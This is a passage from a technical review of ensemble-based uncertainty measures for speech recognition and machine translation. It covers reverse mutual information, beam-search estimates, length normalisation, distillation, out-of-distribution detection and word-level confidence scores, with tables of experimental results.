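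Only mutual information divides total uncertainty into a data part and a knowledge part, but reverse mutual information is more sensitive to extreme disagreement. If the two models' predictions moved to (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), mutual information would rise from 0.368 to 0.637, close to its maximum of 0.693 for two models. Reverse mutual information has no upper limit and would rise from 0.511 to 1.614.

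All three measures are zero when the models agree, even if every model is wrong. Models with the same design and training data can easily share a mistake, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Too many sequences to add up

The same formulas apply to whole outputs if y stands for a sequence instead of a token. The sums then run over every possible sequence, and there are far too many to score because each needs its own pass through the model. A system therefore has to estimate the sums from a small number of outputs, and Malinin and Gales give two ways to do so.

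The joint-sequence estimate uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the system produced. It draws S outputs from the ensemble and averages their negative log-probabilities, dividing each by the output's length L:

H_joint ≈ −(1/S) Σₛ (1/Lₛ) ln P(yₛ | x)

The chain-rule estimate uses the full distribution over the vocabulary at each step. It relies on a rule of information theory, according to which the entropy of a sequence is the sum of the expected entropies of its steps:

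H_chain ≈ (1/S) Σₛ (1/Lₛ) Σₗ H[P(yₗ | earlier tokens of yₛ, x)]

Both estimates approach the exact value as the number of samples grows, but the chain-rule estimate usually needs fewer samples. For example, a one-token output with two possible tokens, of probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.325. With one sample, the joint-sequence estimate is 0.105 if the system draws the likely token and 2.303 if it draws the unlikely one, while the chain-rule estimate is 0.325 in both cases. In longer outputs, the chain-rule estimate still has some noise because the tokens drawn early affect the later distributions.

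This replacement of random draws with exact averages is called Rao–Blackwellisation, and researchers have since applied it to large language models. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that a Rao–Blackwellised estimator of the divergence between two models is unbiased and never has higher variance than plain sampling. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reports very low variance with only two to four sampled continuations.

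The chain-rule estimate of the entropy is more stable, but the joint-sequence estimate is sometimes more useful because it scores only the output the model produced. Suppose a translation model gives "Sitzung" a probability of 0.6 and produces it. If one synonym has the other 0.4, the entropy at that step is 0.67. If the 0.4 is spread evenly over 40 other words, the entropy is 2.15. The chain-rule estimate reflects this difference, whereas the joint-sequence estimate counts the step as −ln 0.6 = 0.51 in both cases. Ignoring the alternatives favours the joint-sequence estimate for error detection, as Malinin and Gales's experiments later confirmed.

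### Using the candidates from beam search

Random sampling is poorly suited to translation and speech recognition. Malinin and Gales note that finding good outputs this way requires a prohibitive number of samples and a separate rule for choosing among them. Working systems instead use beam search, which finishes with several high-probability candidates.

These candidates are not a random sample. Random draws would return a likely output many times and an unlikely one rarely, while the beam contains each candidate exactly once. Malinin and Gales correct for this by importance weighting, which gives each candidate b a weight based on its probability:

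weight of b = P(y_b | x)^(1/T) ÷ Σₖ P(yₖ | x)^(1/T)

The uncertainty estimate is then the weighted average of the candidates' individual scores. A higher temperature T makes the weights more even. If a beam holds three candidates with probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06, while a temperature of 10 gives them weights of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29.

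The weights add up to one even though these three candidates account for only 16% of the total probability. The estimate leaves out the other 84%, just as a lattice leaves out the paths its search discarded. A beam estimate can still rank outputs by uncertainty, but it is not a reliable measure of their entropy.

If the beam holds only one candidate, that candidate has a weight of 1, and the joint-sequence estimate of total uncertainty becomes the negative length-normalised log-probability of the output. This is the simplest confidence score in the field, and any gain from an ensemble has to be measured against it.

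### What ensemble decoding already provides

Estimating the mutual information of a sequence directly requires sampling from every model in the ensemble separately, because mutual information averages over the outputs that each model would produce by itself. An ensemble of ten translation models therefore needs ten extra rounds of decoding.

Reverse mutual information averages over the outputs of the whole ensemble, which the system has to produce anyway. To extend a candidate by one token, the ensemble combines every model's probabilities for that token. When beam search ends, the system therefore already has each model's probability for each candidate. For a single output, the joint-sequence estimate with M models is:

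RMI ≈ (1/L) × [ln P_ensemble(y | x) − (1/M) Σₘ ln Pₘ(y | x)]

Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 to a four-token output, for an average of 0.20. The logarithm of the average is −1.609, and the average of the logarithms is −1.753. The difference is 0.144, or 0.036 per token. If both models assigned the output a probability of 0.20, the difference would be zero.

Another version uses the chain rule and averages the token-level reverse mutual information along the ensemble's outputs. Both versions converge to the exact value when those outputs are sampled randomly from the ensemble.

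Averaging token-level mutual information along the ensemble's outputs approximates the mutual information of the whole sequence without extra decoding. But it compares the models on prefixes that some of them would rarely have produced, so even an unlimited number of samples would not give the exact value. The similar approximation for pairwise divergence has the same flaw. Malinin and Gales still test both, since an inexact score may rank inputs well.

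### Averaging per token or per sequence

An ensemble can average its models' predictions in two ways. Per-sequence averaging multiplies each model's step probabilities to get that model's probability for the whole output, then averages these probabilities across models. Per-token averaging averages the models' probabilities at each step, then multiplies the averages.

The two methods give the same result when the models agree, but can differ considerably when the models disagree. The table shows an example with two models and a two-token output.

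| Model A's step probabilities | Model B's step probabilities | Per sequence | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | (0.09 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

In the first row, one model assigns high probability to the output throughout, and per-sequence averaging preserves this. In the second row, each model assigns low probability to one half of the output. Per-token averaging cannot distinguish the two cases.

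Per-sequence averaging is equivalent to reweighting the models after each token. After the first token in the first row, model A has a weight of 0.9 and model B a weight of 0.1, because those are the probabilities they assigned to that token. The combined probability of the second token is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying this by the first token's combined probability, 0.5, gives a sequence probability of 0.41. Per-token averaging keeps the models' weights equal throughout.

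Only per-sequence averaging strictly fits the sequence-level definitions, in which one model produces all the tokens of an output. Yet Malinin and Gales found that per-token averaging gave slightly more accurate translations and transcripts. They suggest that it suits beam search, which also works token by token. A system can decode with one kind of average and compute uncertainty with the other, since both use the same probabilities from the same models.

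### Correcting for length

The formulas above divide by length, which puts short and long outputs on the same scale. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the joint probability is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty, but the average log-probability per token is −0.105 in both cases.

Dividing by length can matter more than the choice of measure. Malinin and Gales ranked meeting transcripts by the joint-sequence estimate of total uncertainty, with and without this division. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) was 66.8% with it and 26.6% without it. For English–German news translation, the PRR was 46.6% with it and 30.7% without it.

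Dividing by length can also hide a single very unlikely token. Suppose a 20-token output has nineteen tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one with 0.01. Its average log-probability is −0.24, about the same as that of an output whose tokens all have a probability of 0.79. The first output probably contains a serious error, while the second may be a sound translation that could have been worded in several ways.

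Malinin and Gales think something similar explains the one clear exception in their tests. When they gave French sentences to an English–German system, the models mostly copied the words into the output with high confidence. Reverse mutual information separated the French sentences from English ones better without length normalisation (an AUROC of 87.7%, against 79.6% with it). They think the models probably disagreed sharply on the occasional word they failed to copy, and that averaging over the whole sentence weakened this signal.

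A compromise is to divide the log-probability by less than the full length. Xiao and colleagues divide it by ((5 + L) ÷ 6)^0.6, a length penalty from beam search, where L is the number of tokens. This gives the five-token output a score of −0.39 and the twenty-token output a score of −0.90, so the longer output still scores worse, but by less than without a correction.

Even a full per-token average can depend on length, because a model's confidence may change over the course of a sentence. In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023) found that a five-model translation ensemble was less uncertain about longer outputs. When they used its total uncertainty to distinguish specialised Wikipedia articles from news, the AUROC was 30.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They suggest this was partly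 because the unfamiliar Wikipedia sentences were longer.

### Simpler measures of disagreement

Earlier work on translation measured disagreement more directly. One approach was to compute a variance across models or dropout runs, as Dong and colleagues did for programs. It can be the variance of the output's probability or of its log-probability per token:

V_prob = variance over m of Pₘ(y | x)

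V_log = variance over m of (1/L) ln Pₘ(y | x)

The variance of raw probabilities shrinks as the probabilities approach zero. Suppose one run gives every token a probability of 0.9 and another gives every token 0.8. The variance of the two output probabilities is 0.017 for five tokens but only 0.003 for twenty, although the token probabilities differ by the same amount. The variance of the log-probability per token is 0.0035 in both cases.

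An unfamiliar input can therefore look safe because every model gives the output a tiny probability. When Malinin and Gales played French speech to English recognisers, the variance of raw probabilities gave an AUROC of 7.9%, meaning the variance was nearly always lower for French than for English. The variance of log-probabilities per token gave an AUROC of 98.0%.

Xiao and colleagues compared the output texts instead of their probabilities. Their measure, BLEU variance, runs beam search several times with different units of the network switched off, then computes how much the resulting translations differ:

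BLEU variance = average over pairs i ≠ j of (1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ))²

BLEU here runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical sentences. If three runs produce two identical translations and a third that scores 0.4 against each of them, the squared differences from 1 are 0, 0.36 and 0.36, and their mean, the BLEU variance, is 0.24. The system returns the translation that differs least from the others, here one of the identical pair.

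The measure is modeled on the variance of numbers, which can be computed from the differences between pairs without first finding the mean. This is useful for sentences because the mean of several sentences has no clear definition. Xiao and colleagues designed it to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as their Dutch sentences.

BLEU variance cannot distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning. "Die Sitzung beginnt um neun" and "Das Treffen fängt um neun an" both mean "The meeting starts at nine", but they share few phrases, so two runs that produced them would appear to disagree strongly. If a model assigns two good wordings almost equal probability, switching off a few units may change which one it produces. Some data uncertainty therefore enters a measure intended for knowledge uncertainty. Semantic entropy, a later method for large language models, addresses this by grouping outputs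 by meaning.

Malinin and Gales add two objections to this measure. Longer translations have more chances to differ in wording, which may bias the measure towards higher uncertainty for them. The measure also requires a separate beam search for every model or dropout run, whereas reverse mutual information needs only one search with the whole ensemble.

### Reducing the cost of an ensemble

Even a single search with an ensemble requires running every model, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of models. The five-model ensemble of Fathullah and colleagues had 304.5 million parameters, compared with 60.9 million for a single model, and took five times as long to train.

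The simplest way to reduce an ensemble's computation is to use fewer models. Malinin and Gales found that four to six translation models gave most of the improvement in accuracy of their full ensemble of ten, and two to three speech models gave most of the improvement of their full ensemble of six.

An ensemble can also come from a single training run. Malinin and Gales saved a translation model after each of its last ten passes through the training data and treated the ten versions as an ensemble. With the best measure for each ensemble, this ensemble detected English sentences with scrambled word order almost as well as ten independently trained models did (an AUROC of 96.4%, against 96.9%). It was worse at detecting German sentences given to the English–German system (82.3%, against 89.2%). This method avoids training ten separate models, but the system still has to run all ten versions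 on every input.

Distillation avoids running the whole ensemble by training one model, the student, to imitate it. Ordinary distillation teaches the student only the ensemble's average prediction, so information about disagreement is lost. In the first example, the student cannot distinguish two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) from two that both predict (0.5, 0.5), because the average is the same.

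Distribution distillation also teaches the student how the models' predictions are spread out. *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical Error Correction* (2020) extended this method to sequences. At each step, the student predicts the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible predictions. For two tokens, parameters of 50 and 50 describe an ensemble whose members all predict something close to (0.5, 0.5). Parameters of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same average prediction but describe members that mostly favour one token or the other.

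This approach was difficult to train with large vocabularies. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, report that the standard training method did not even begin to converge with 40,000 tokens. A translation model typically gives most of the probability to a few tokens and tiny amounts to thousands of others, and the training method responded more strongly to the improbable tokens than to the probable ones. Ryabinin and colleagues instead summarised the ensemble's predictions at each step in a Dirichlet distribution with the same average and a similar spread, and trained the student to match it.

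The student's translations scored 29.5 BLEU, between the single model's 28.8 and the ten-model ensemble's 30.1. The table gives each system's AUROC, in per cent, for distinguishing unusual inputs from ordinary English news. The ensemble and the student use reverse mutual information, while the single model uses entropy because it has no disagreement to measure.

| Unusual input to the English–German system | Single model | Ensemble of ten | Student |
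|---|---|---|---|
| English with scrambled word order | 80.7 | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| Transcripts of audiobooks | 73.7 | 73.7 | 78.5 |
| German | 32.8 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| French | 27.1 | 73.6 | 60.1 |

The student matched or beat the ensemble on English inputs but lost much of its advantage on foreign languages, although it still did far better than a single model. A student learns how the ensemble behaves only on the inputs used for distillation, which here came from the original training data, so it did not learn how much the ten models would disagree about French.

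Fathullah and colleagues instead trained a student to model the ensemble's logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, using a Laplace distribution with an average and a spread for each token. Using mutual information to distinguish medical sentences from news, the student reached an AUROC of 73.1%, compared with 61.9% for an ensemble of five independently trained models. In a larger English–Russian system, the figures were 63.4% and 53.2%. That student had 320 million parameters, compared with 1.35 billion for the ensemble. It took 2.2 times as long to train as a single model, including the time to train its teacher, an ensemble that needed less compute than the independently trained one.

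The student surprisingly outperformed the kind of ensemble it imitates, and much of the gain seems to come from how uncertainty is measured. When Fathullah and colleagues fitted Laplace distributions directly to the logits of the ensemble's five models and drew new predictions from them, its AUROC on medical sentences rose from 61.9% to 72.1% without any distillation, but its AUROC on Reddit comments fell from 63.7% to 56.1%. The student's uncertainty was also almost unrelated to output length, which removed the bias that had made the ensemble overconfident on long sentences. Fathullah and colleagues do not establish why modelling the logits helps.

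## What happened when the same measures were tried on speech recognition and translation?

Malinin and Gales tested their measures on an ensemble of six speech recognisers and two ensembles of ten translation models each. They trained the recognisers on 960 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. They trained the English–German models on 4.5 million sentence pairs and the English–French models on 40.8 million, both from the public datasets of the WMT translation competitions. All the models were Transformers, the dominant neural network design in translation by then. Models in the same ensemble differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data.

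Averaging the models improved accuracy most where the recogniser was weakest. Word error rate fell from 5.6% to 4.2% on clean audiobooks and from 79% to 50% on meetings. Translation scores rose by a little over one BLEU point in each language pair.

### Ranking transcripts and translations by quality

For error detection, Malinin and Gales ranked each system's outputs by uncertainty and compared the ranking with sentence-level word error rate or BLEU. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), in per cent, calculated using only the system's top output for each input.

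| Test set | Total uncertainty, joint-sequence | Total uncertainty, chain-rule | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information, joint-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 65.9 | 61.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Harder audiobooks | 71.7 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| Meetings | 66.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 63.5 |
| English–German news | 45.8 | 28.1 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| English–French news | 39.0 | 25.9 | 29.8 | 32.4 |

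The joint-sequence estimate of total uncertainty detected errors best on every test set. For a single output, this estimate is the negative length-normalised log-probability, which is the simplest of the scores.

The chain-rule estimate lost 17.7 points in English–German translation, but only 4.7 points on clean audiobooks, when it included tokens that the system did not produce. Malinin and Gales attribute the difference to translation's greater intrinsic uncertainty. The loss was also large on meetings (9.6 points), where the recogniser spread its probability over more tokens than on audiobooks. The spread of probability therefore seems to matter more than the task.

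Measures of disagreement leave out data uncertainty by design, but data uncertainty also causes errors. A mumbled word can lead to a mistake even when all six recognisers are unsure in the same way. Disagreement was more useful on less familiar text. In a separate run with per-sequence averaging, reverse mutual information scored 16.2 points below total uncertainty on English–German news and 6.6 points below it on medical summaries. In English–French, the gap shrank from 6.4 points to 0.2. More of the errors on medical text probably came from things the models had not learned.

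### Finding the wrong words in a transcript

Malinin and Gales tested error detection on individual tokens only for speech recognition. They aligned each transcript with the correct one and labelled every substituted or extra token as an error. They left out missing words because these leave no token to score.

The simplest score, the negative log-probability of the token the recogniser produced, was again the best. The table compares its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) with the share of wrong tokens, which is the AUPR that guessing would achieve.

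| Test set | AUPR, % | Wrong tokens, % | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 36.3 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Harder audiobooks | 43.3 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Meetings | 74.6 | 41.2 | 1.8 |

The meetings have the highest AUPR mainly because they contain the most errors. Relative to guessing, the detector did best on clean audiobooks. But even there, an AUPR of 36.3% means that, averaged over levels of recall, about 64% of the flagged tokens had been transcribed correctly.

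The entropy of the recogniser's prediction did slightly worse, with an AUPR of 34.7% on clean audiobooks, because it measures the risk of an error at a position rather than the risk that a particular token is wrong. If a recogniser gives "gate" a probability of 0.7 and "gates" 0.3, the entropy is 0.61 whichever word ends up in the transcript. The token's own score is 0.36 for "gate" and 1.20 for "gates". Reverse mutual information had an AUPR of only 27.6%.

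### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The next table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The familiar inputs are clean audiobooks for speech and English news for translation. Both measures are joint-sequence estimates that use all the candidates left at the end of beam search.

| System | Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Reverse mutual information |
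|---|---|---|---|
| English recogniser | Harder audiobooks | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| | Meetings | 97.9 | 97.4 |
| | French speech | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| English–German translation | Transcripts of audiobooks | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| | English with scrambled word order | 82.7 | 96.5 |
| | French | 21.7 | 79.6 |
| | German | 34.9 | 89.2 |
| English–French translation | Transcripts of audiobooks | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| | English with scrambled word order | 92.1 | 98.7 |
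| | French | 42.1 | 94.8 |
| | German | 14.5 | 67.8 |

In speech recognition, the choice of measure made almost no difference. Malinin and Gales think this is because a recogniser usually puts nearly all its probability on one token and becomes less certain when the audio is unfamiliar, so total uncertainty is enough to detect such audio without measuring disagreement.

It is unclear from the speech results which feature of the audio the recogniser responded to. The French clips were about half as long as the audiobook clips, and they came from Common Voice, which stores recordings as MP3 files, while LibriSpeech uses a lossless format. Malinin and Gales report no results for English clips from Common Voice, which would have separated the effect of the language from that of the recording. The harder audiobooks are the same kind of material as the familiar set and differ mainly in being noisier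 and more difficult to transcribe, so an AUROC of 76% on them partly measures error detection.

### Confident copying

Total uncertainty failed when the translation systems received text in the wrong language. Given French or German, the English–German models mostly copied the input into the output with high confidence, so their total uncertainty was lower than for ordinary English. When calculated from only the top output, total uncertainty detected French with an AUROC of 18.5%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the score would not have solved the problem, because it would have made scrambled English look familiar.

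Copying did much less harm to detection based on disagreement between the models, especially when the estimate included several candidates. For German input, detection with reverse mutual information rose from 76.0% with the top output alone to 89.2% with all five candidates in the English–German system, and from 39.2% to 67.8% in the English–French system. In both systems, a completely unfamiliar language was harder to detect than the language the system was trained to produce. Malinin and Gales suggest that copying may be so strong in an unfamiliar language that even disagreement becomes unreliable.

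To test the role of copying, they had the models score fixed outputs instead of generating their own. The table gives the AUROC (%) for the English–German ensemble, using chain-rule estimates. The familiar cases are English sentences paired with their German translations.

| Input and fixed output | Total uncertainty | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| German with its English translation | 98.3 | 99.5 |
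| French with its English translation | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| German copied unchanged | 22.4 | 67.1 |
| English copied unchanged | 62.2 | 82.7 |

Replacing the translation with a copy of the input reduced the AUROC of total uncertainty on the same German sentences from 98.3% to 22.4%, which is strong evidence that copying caused the failure. Malinin and Gales probably go too far in concluding that foreign text would be as easy to detect as foreign speech without copying. English output is itself abnormal for a model trained to produce German, so some of the 98.3% comes from the unusual output rather than the unusual input.

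BLEU variance also fails when models copy, because their outputs agree if they all copy the same sentence. The measure's AUROC was 46.8% for French and 36.1% for German. Xiao and colleagues had used it to detect Dutch input to a German–English system, so its success may depend on whether a system copies.

Malinin and Gales call reverse mutual information consistently the most informative measure of disagreement, but simpler measures matched or beat it on foreign text. The variance of the length-normalised probabilities reached 90.0% on German, against 89.2% for reverse mutual information. The variance of the log-probabilities without length normalisation reached 89.4% on French, against 79.6%. Neither was dependable elsewhere, as the first dropped to 77.6% on French speech and the second to 66.5% on transcripts of audiobooks. Reverse mutual information performed reasonably well on every shift.

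### Why was speech easier?

One of the reasons Malinin and Gales give for the better results in speech is that audio contains more information than text, including the speaker's voice, background noise and recording conditions. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and some of their results suggest other explanations. Text alone was enough to detect scrambled English almost perfectly. French was much easier to detect as speech than as text, but copying could account for much of that difference, because a recogniser can't copy audio into its transcript.

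There is better evidence that translation is harder because a sentence has many valid translations. If much of total uncertainty is harmless ambiguity, removing it should help to detect unfamiliar text. Reverse mutual information detected scrambled English better than total uncertainty did, by 13.8 points in English–German, even though the systems had no foreign text to copy, but it made no such difference in speech recognition.

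Giving more weight to the alternative candidates from beam search improved OOD detection in translation but worsened it in speech recognition. Malinin and Gales suggest that competing translations may be equally good and so contain useful information, while a recording has only one correct transcript. But they describe the decline in speech recognition as surprising and did not establish its cause.

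Malinin and Gales argue that translation's PRR is lower because BLEU is a poor label, which penalises a detector for correctly rating an unusually worded translation as safe. The way BLEU scores are spread also limits what any ranking can gain, unlike the spread of errors in audiobook transcripts, most of which have few errors while a small number have many. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because errors in the meeting transcripts were spread much as BLEU scores were, yet the PRR was 66.8% for meetings and 45.8% for English–German. Either BLEU's mistakes lower the figure, or the translation models' probabilities are worse at identifying bad outputs. Separating these effects would require human ratings of the translations, which Malinin and Gales did not use.

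### Different scores for errors and unfamiliar text

For speech, total uncertainty was at or near the top in both error detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. For translation, the best measure depended on the task. In English–German, total uncertainty scored 45.8% at ranking errors, compared with 28.9% for reverse mutual information, but only 34.9% at detecting German input, compared with 89.2%. Including more candidates also improved OOD detection, but it had little effect on error detection or made it worse. Information about other outputs mostly adds noise when the task is to find an error in one particular output, but it helps detect an unfamiliar input because such an input can affect all of them.

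Later work confirmed that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and detecting errors can conflict. *RainProof* (Darrin and Piantanida, 2023) found that an OOD detector may discard inputs that a text generator handled well and keep inputs that the generator handled badly. Filtering out unfamiliar inputs can therefore lower the average quality of the remaining outputs.

### Later tests

The original experiments covered only a few distribution shifts and used one architecture for each task. Malinin and Gales trained one ensemble for each system and gave no margins of error for detection. Small differences, such as 74.1% against 75.0% on audiobook transcripts, are therefore not meaningful. They also left out supervised detectors because, to their knowledge, nobody had applied them to autoregressive models.

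Ryabinin and colleagues, a group that included both Malinin and Gales, repeated part of the translation work in 2021 with ten English–German models. As before, the ensemble's entropy had a much lower AUROC than reverse mutual information, at 25.0% on French and 39.5% on German, but it ranked errors better (a PRR of 30.2%, against 26.0%). Their results also suggest that error detection may not need an ensemble. The entropy of a single model had a PRR of 36.0%, higher than either ensemble measure, although the ensemble produced better translations.

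Tests on ordinary unfamiliar text gave much weaker results. Fathullah and colleagues tested their five-model ensembles on three collections without scrambled sentences or foreign input. The table shows their AUROCs in per cent, with mutual information as the measure of disagreement.

| Unfamiliar text | English–German, total uncertainty | English–German, disagreement | English–Russian, total uncertainty | English–Russian, disagreement |
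|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical articles | 48.0 | 61.9 | 39.3 | 53.2 |
| Reddit comments | 64.5 | 63.7 | 70.8 | 69.0 |
| Wikipedia articles about Kyoto | 30.1 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.3 |

Disagreement helped on the medical and Wikipedia articles but not on Reddit comments, and in one case it did worse than chance. The high figures in the original translation experiments therefore depend on the choice of extreme inputs, and anyone who used them to predict performance on a new subject would greatly overestimate it. These later tests covered only translation, so they provide no evidence for or against the speech results.

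In image classification, the advantage of measuring disagreement mostly disappears. Ryabinin and colleagues also tested ten image classifiers, and entropy beat reverse mutual information on three of four collections of unfamiliar images. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) suggests that this is because models that are individually unsure have little room to disagree confidently. The exception in both papers was ImageNet-O, an adversarial collection on which classifiers tend to be confident, and the 2022 paper compares this to the copying in translation. Disagreement seems most useful when each model is confident about an input that should have made it unsure. That would also explain why measuring disagreement added so little in speech, where unfamiliar audio made the recognisers less certain.

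By 2023, ensembles were no longer clearly the best option even for OOD detection. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) found that methods based on the density of a model's internal representations often outperformed ensembles with much less computation.

Researchers have also tested some of the trained detectors that the original comparison lacked. *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compared a learned confidence score with sentence probability on five collections of unfamiliar text, and the learned score did better on the three that were hardest to detect. *AP-OOD* (2026) trained detectors for an English–French Transformer on 100,000 familiar examples and 100,000 auxiliary examples standing in for unfamiliar text. Even with labelled examples, the AUROC of one established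 method, Deep SAD, ranged from 97% on one kind of unfamiliar input to about 52%, close to chance, on another.

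## Can a speech recogniser tell which words it got wrong?

In Malinin and Gales's speech experiments, the best sign of a wrong token was a low probability for that token. This was also one of the few signs available by 2020, when many recognisers were end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns audio into text. These systems are usually autoregressive, so they have no word lattice from which to compute a posterior for each word. They do produce a probability for each token, using the softmax function to convert the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one.

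A softmax probability has a narrower meaning than a lattice posterior. The posterior of "gate" adds up the probabilities of every candidate transcript with "gate" in that place. The softmax probability of "gate" is only its chance of coming next, given the words already in the transcript, and those words may be wrong. Suppose the speaker says "recognise speech" and the recogniser writes "wreck a nice", then gives "beach" a probability of 0.95. "Beach" follows naturally from the earlier words and roughly matches the sound, but it is still an error. In training, the network normally sees only correct earlier words, so Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, say it is uncertain how well calibrated its probabilities are after a mistake.

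Li and colleagues compared an end-to-end recogniser with an older statistical one, both trained on the same 100 hours of audiobooks and with word error rates of 7 to 8%. They kept only the utterances whose confidence scores were above a threshold. Raising the threshold steadily lowered the older system's error rate on the remaining utterances. But the end-to-end system's error rate rose sharply at high thresholds, because some of its most confident transcripts were wrong.

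### Early tests with noise and dropout

The speech experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel covered only out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but they offer some evidence about what softmax probabilities measure. Their recogniser predicted phones for recordings from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences, using connectionist temporal classification (CTC), where the network predicts either a phone or a "blank" at each moment. The network predicts blanks so often, and with such high probability, that they hide any uncertainty about the phones, so Hendrycks and Gimpel left the blank out when computing the probabilities. The AUROC was then 98 to 100% for separating noisy recordings from clean ones and 85% for Chinese speech.

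They also trained a simpler network to classify the phone at the centre of a short window of audio. Noise barely affected its error rate, which was 29.7% on the ordinary test recordings and 30.4% on the distorted ones. Its softmax probabilities were much worse than the first network's at detecting the noise, with an AUROC of 68% for restaurant sounds and an average of 80% over all the unfamiliar inputs. The two networks differ in several ways, but the results suggest that softmax probability reflects how difficult the audio is for the network more than how unfamiliar it is, which helps in detecting errors but is a weakness in detecting OOD inputs.

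Hendrycks and Gimpel detected the noise itself by adding an "abnormality module", a few extra layers trained to distinguish clean speech from speech with artificial noise. The module raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%, although it was not trained on the real noises used in the test.

In *Analyzing Uncertainties in Speech Recognition Using Dropout*, Vyas, Dighe and colleagues (2019) looked for errors in individual words. They transcribed each recording several times with Monte Carlo dropout and aligned the results with the transcript from the full network. A word's confidence was the share of runs that had the same word in the same place. The table shows part of their example, which used four runs.

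| Full network's transcript | i | i | agree | with | the | or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | i | say | agree | with | you | (no word) |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Two of the three errors, "the" and "or", have low confidence. The first "i" is right but also has low confidence, so flagging it would be a false alarm. The second "i" is wrong but has the highest possible confidence, because all four runs made the same mistake.

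Vyas and colleagues trained two recognisers on 110 hours of Switchboard telephone calls. They measured how well flagged words matched real errors by dividing the number of words that were both flagged and wrong by the number that were flagged, wrong or both. Dropout scored 0.59 for one recogniser and 0.61 for the other. Confidences computed from each recogniser's list of best candidates scored 0.50 and 0.41. A third set of scores, apparently the lattice confidences of the Kaldi speech toolkit, reached 0.58 for both. Dropout was therefore only slightly better than the lattice confidences at locating errors, but it does not need a lattice.

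Dropout had a clearer advantage in estimating word error rate without a correct transcript. For utterances of one to three words, the CTC recogniser's true error rate was 30.6%. The dropout estimate was 34.4%, while the estimate from the candidate list was 93.1%. Dropout runs can all return the same transcript, but the candidates on a list always differ, so an estimate based on their differences can be high even when the recogniser gives one candidate nearly all the probability.

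### From tokens to words

End-to-end recognisers usually build words from smaller tokens, but a person correcting a transcript needs a confidence score for each word. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021) compared ways to compute these scores in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*. They trained a Transformer on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested it on four collections. Its word error rate was 2.7% on clean audiobooks, 6.0% on harder audiobooks, 13.3% on TED talks and 28.6% on Common Voice, a collection of short texts read by volunteers.

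Each token's score was either the log-probability of the most likely token or the negative entropy of the whole predicted distribution. A word's score was the sum, average or minimum of its token scores. Suppose a word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The sum of the log-probabilities is −0.62, the average is −0.31 and the minimum is −0.51. A word of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a sum of −0.53 but an average of only −0.11. Summing therefore penalises words with more tokens, which helped because those words were more often wrong.

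Without further adjustment, summed log-probability had an AUROC of 82.4% on clean audiobooks, 81.8% on harder audiobooks and 80.0% on TED talks, but only 64.8% on Common Voice. Oneață and colleagues warn against comparing the collections directly, since the recogniser's errors differ in each. Even so, the score would have given users little help in finding the recogniser's mistakes on Common Voice.

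They tried to improve the scores on TED talks with temperature scaling and with dropout, averaging token probabilities over 64 runs. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), in per cent, with wrong words as the positive class.

| Token score and pooling | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, sum | 40.0 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
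| Log-probability, minimum | 39.7 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
| Log-probability, average | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Negative entropy, sum | 35.0 | 42.2 | 33.1 | 43.6 |
| Negative entropy, minimum | 37.6 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 42.2 |
| Negative entropy, average | 36.3 | 40.2 | 38.0 | 41.2 |

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of words because it alters the entropy of some predictions more than others. Combining it with summed entropy gained 7.2 points and took almost no computation. Adding 64 dropout runs gained another 1.4 points. But the temperature was set using transcribed TED talks, so getting the same gain on a new kind of speech requires some correct transcripts of it.

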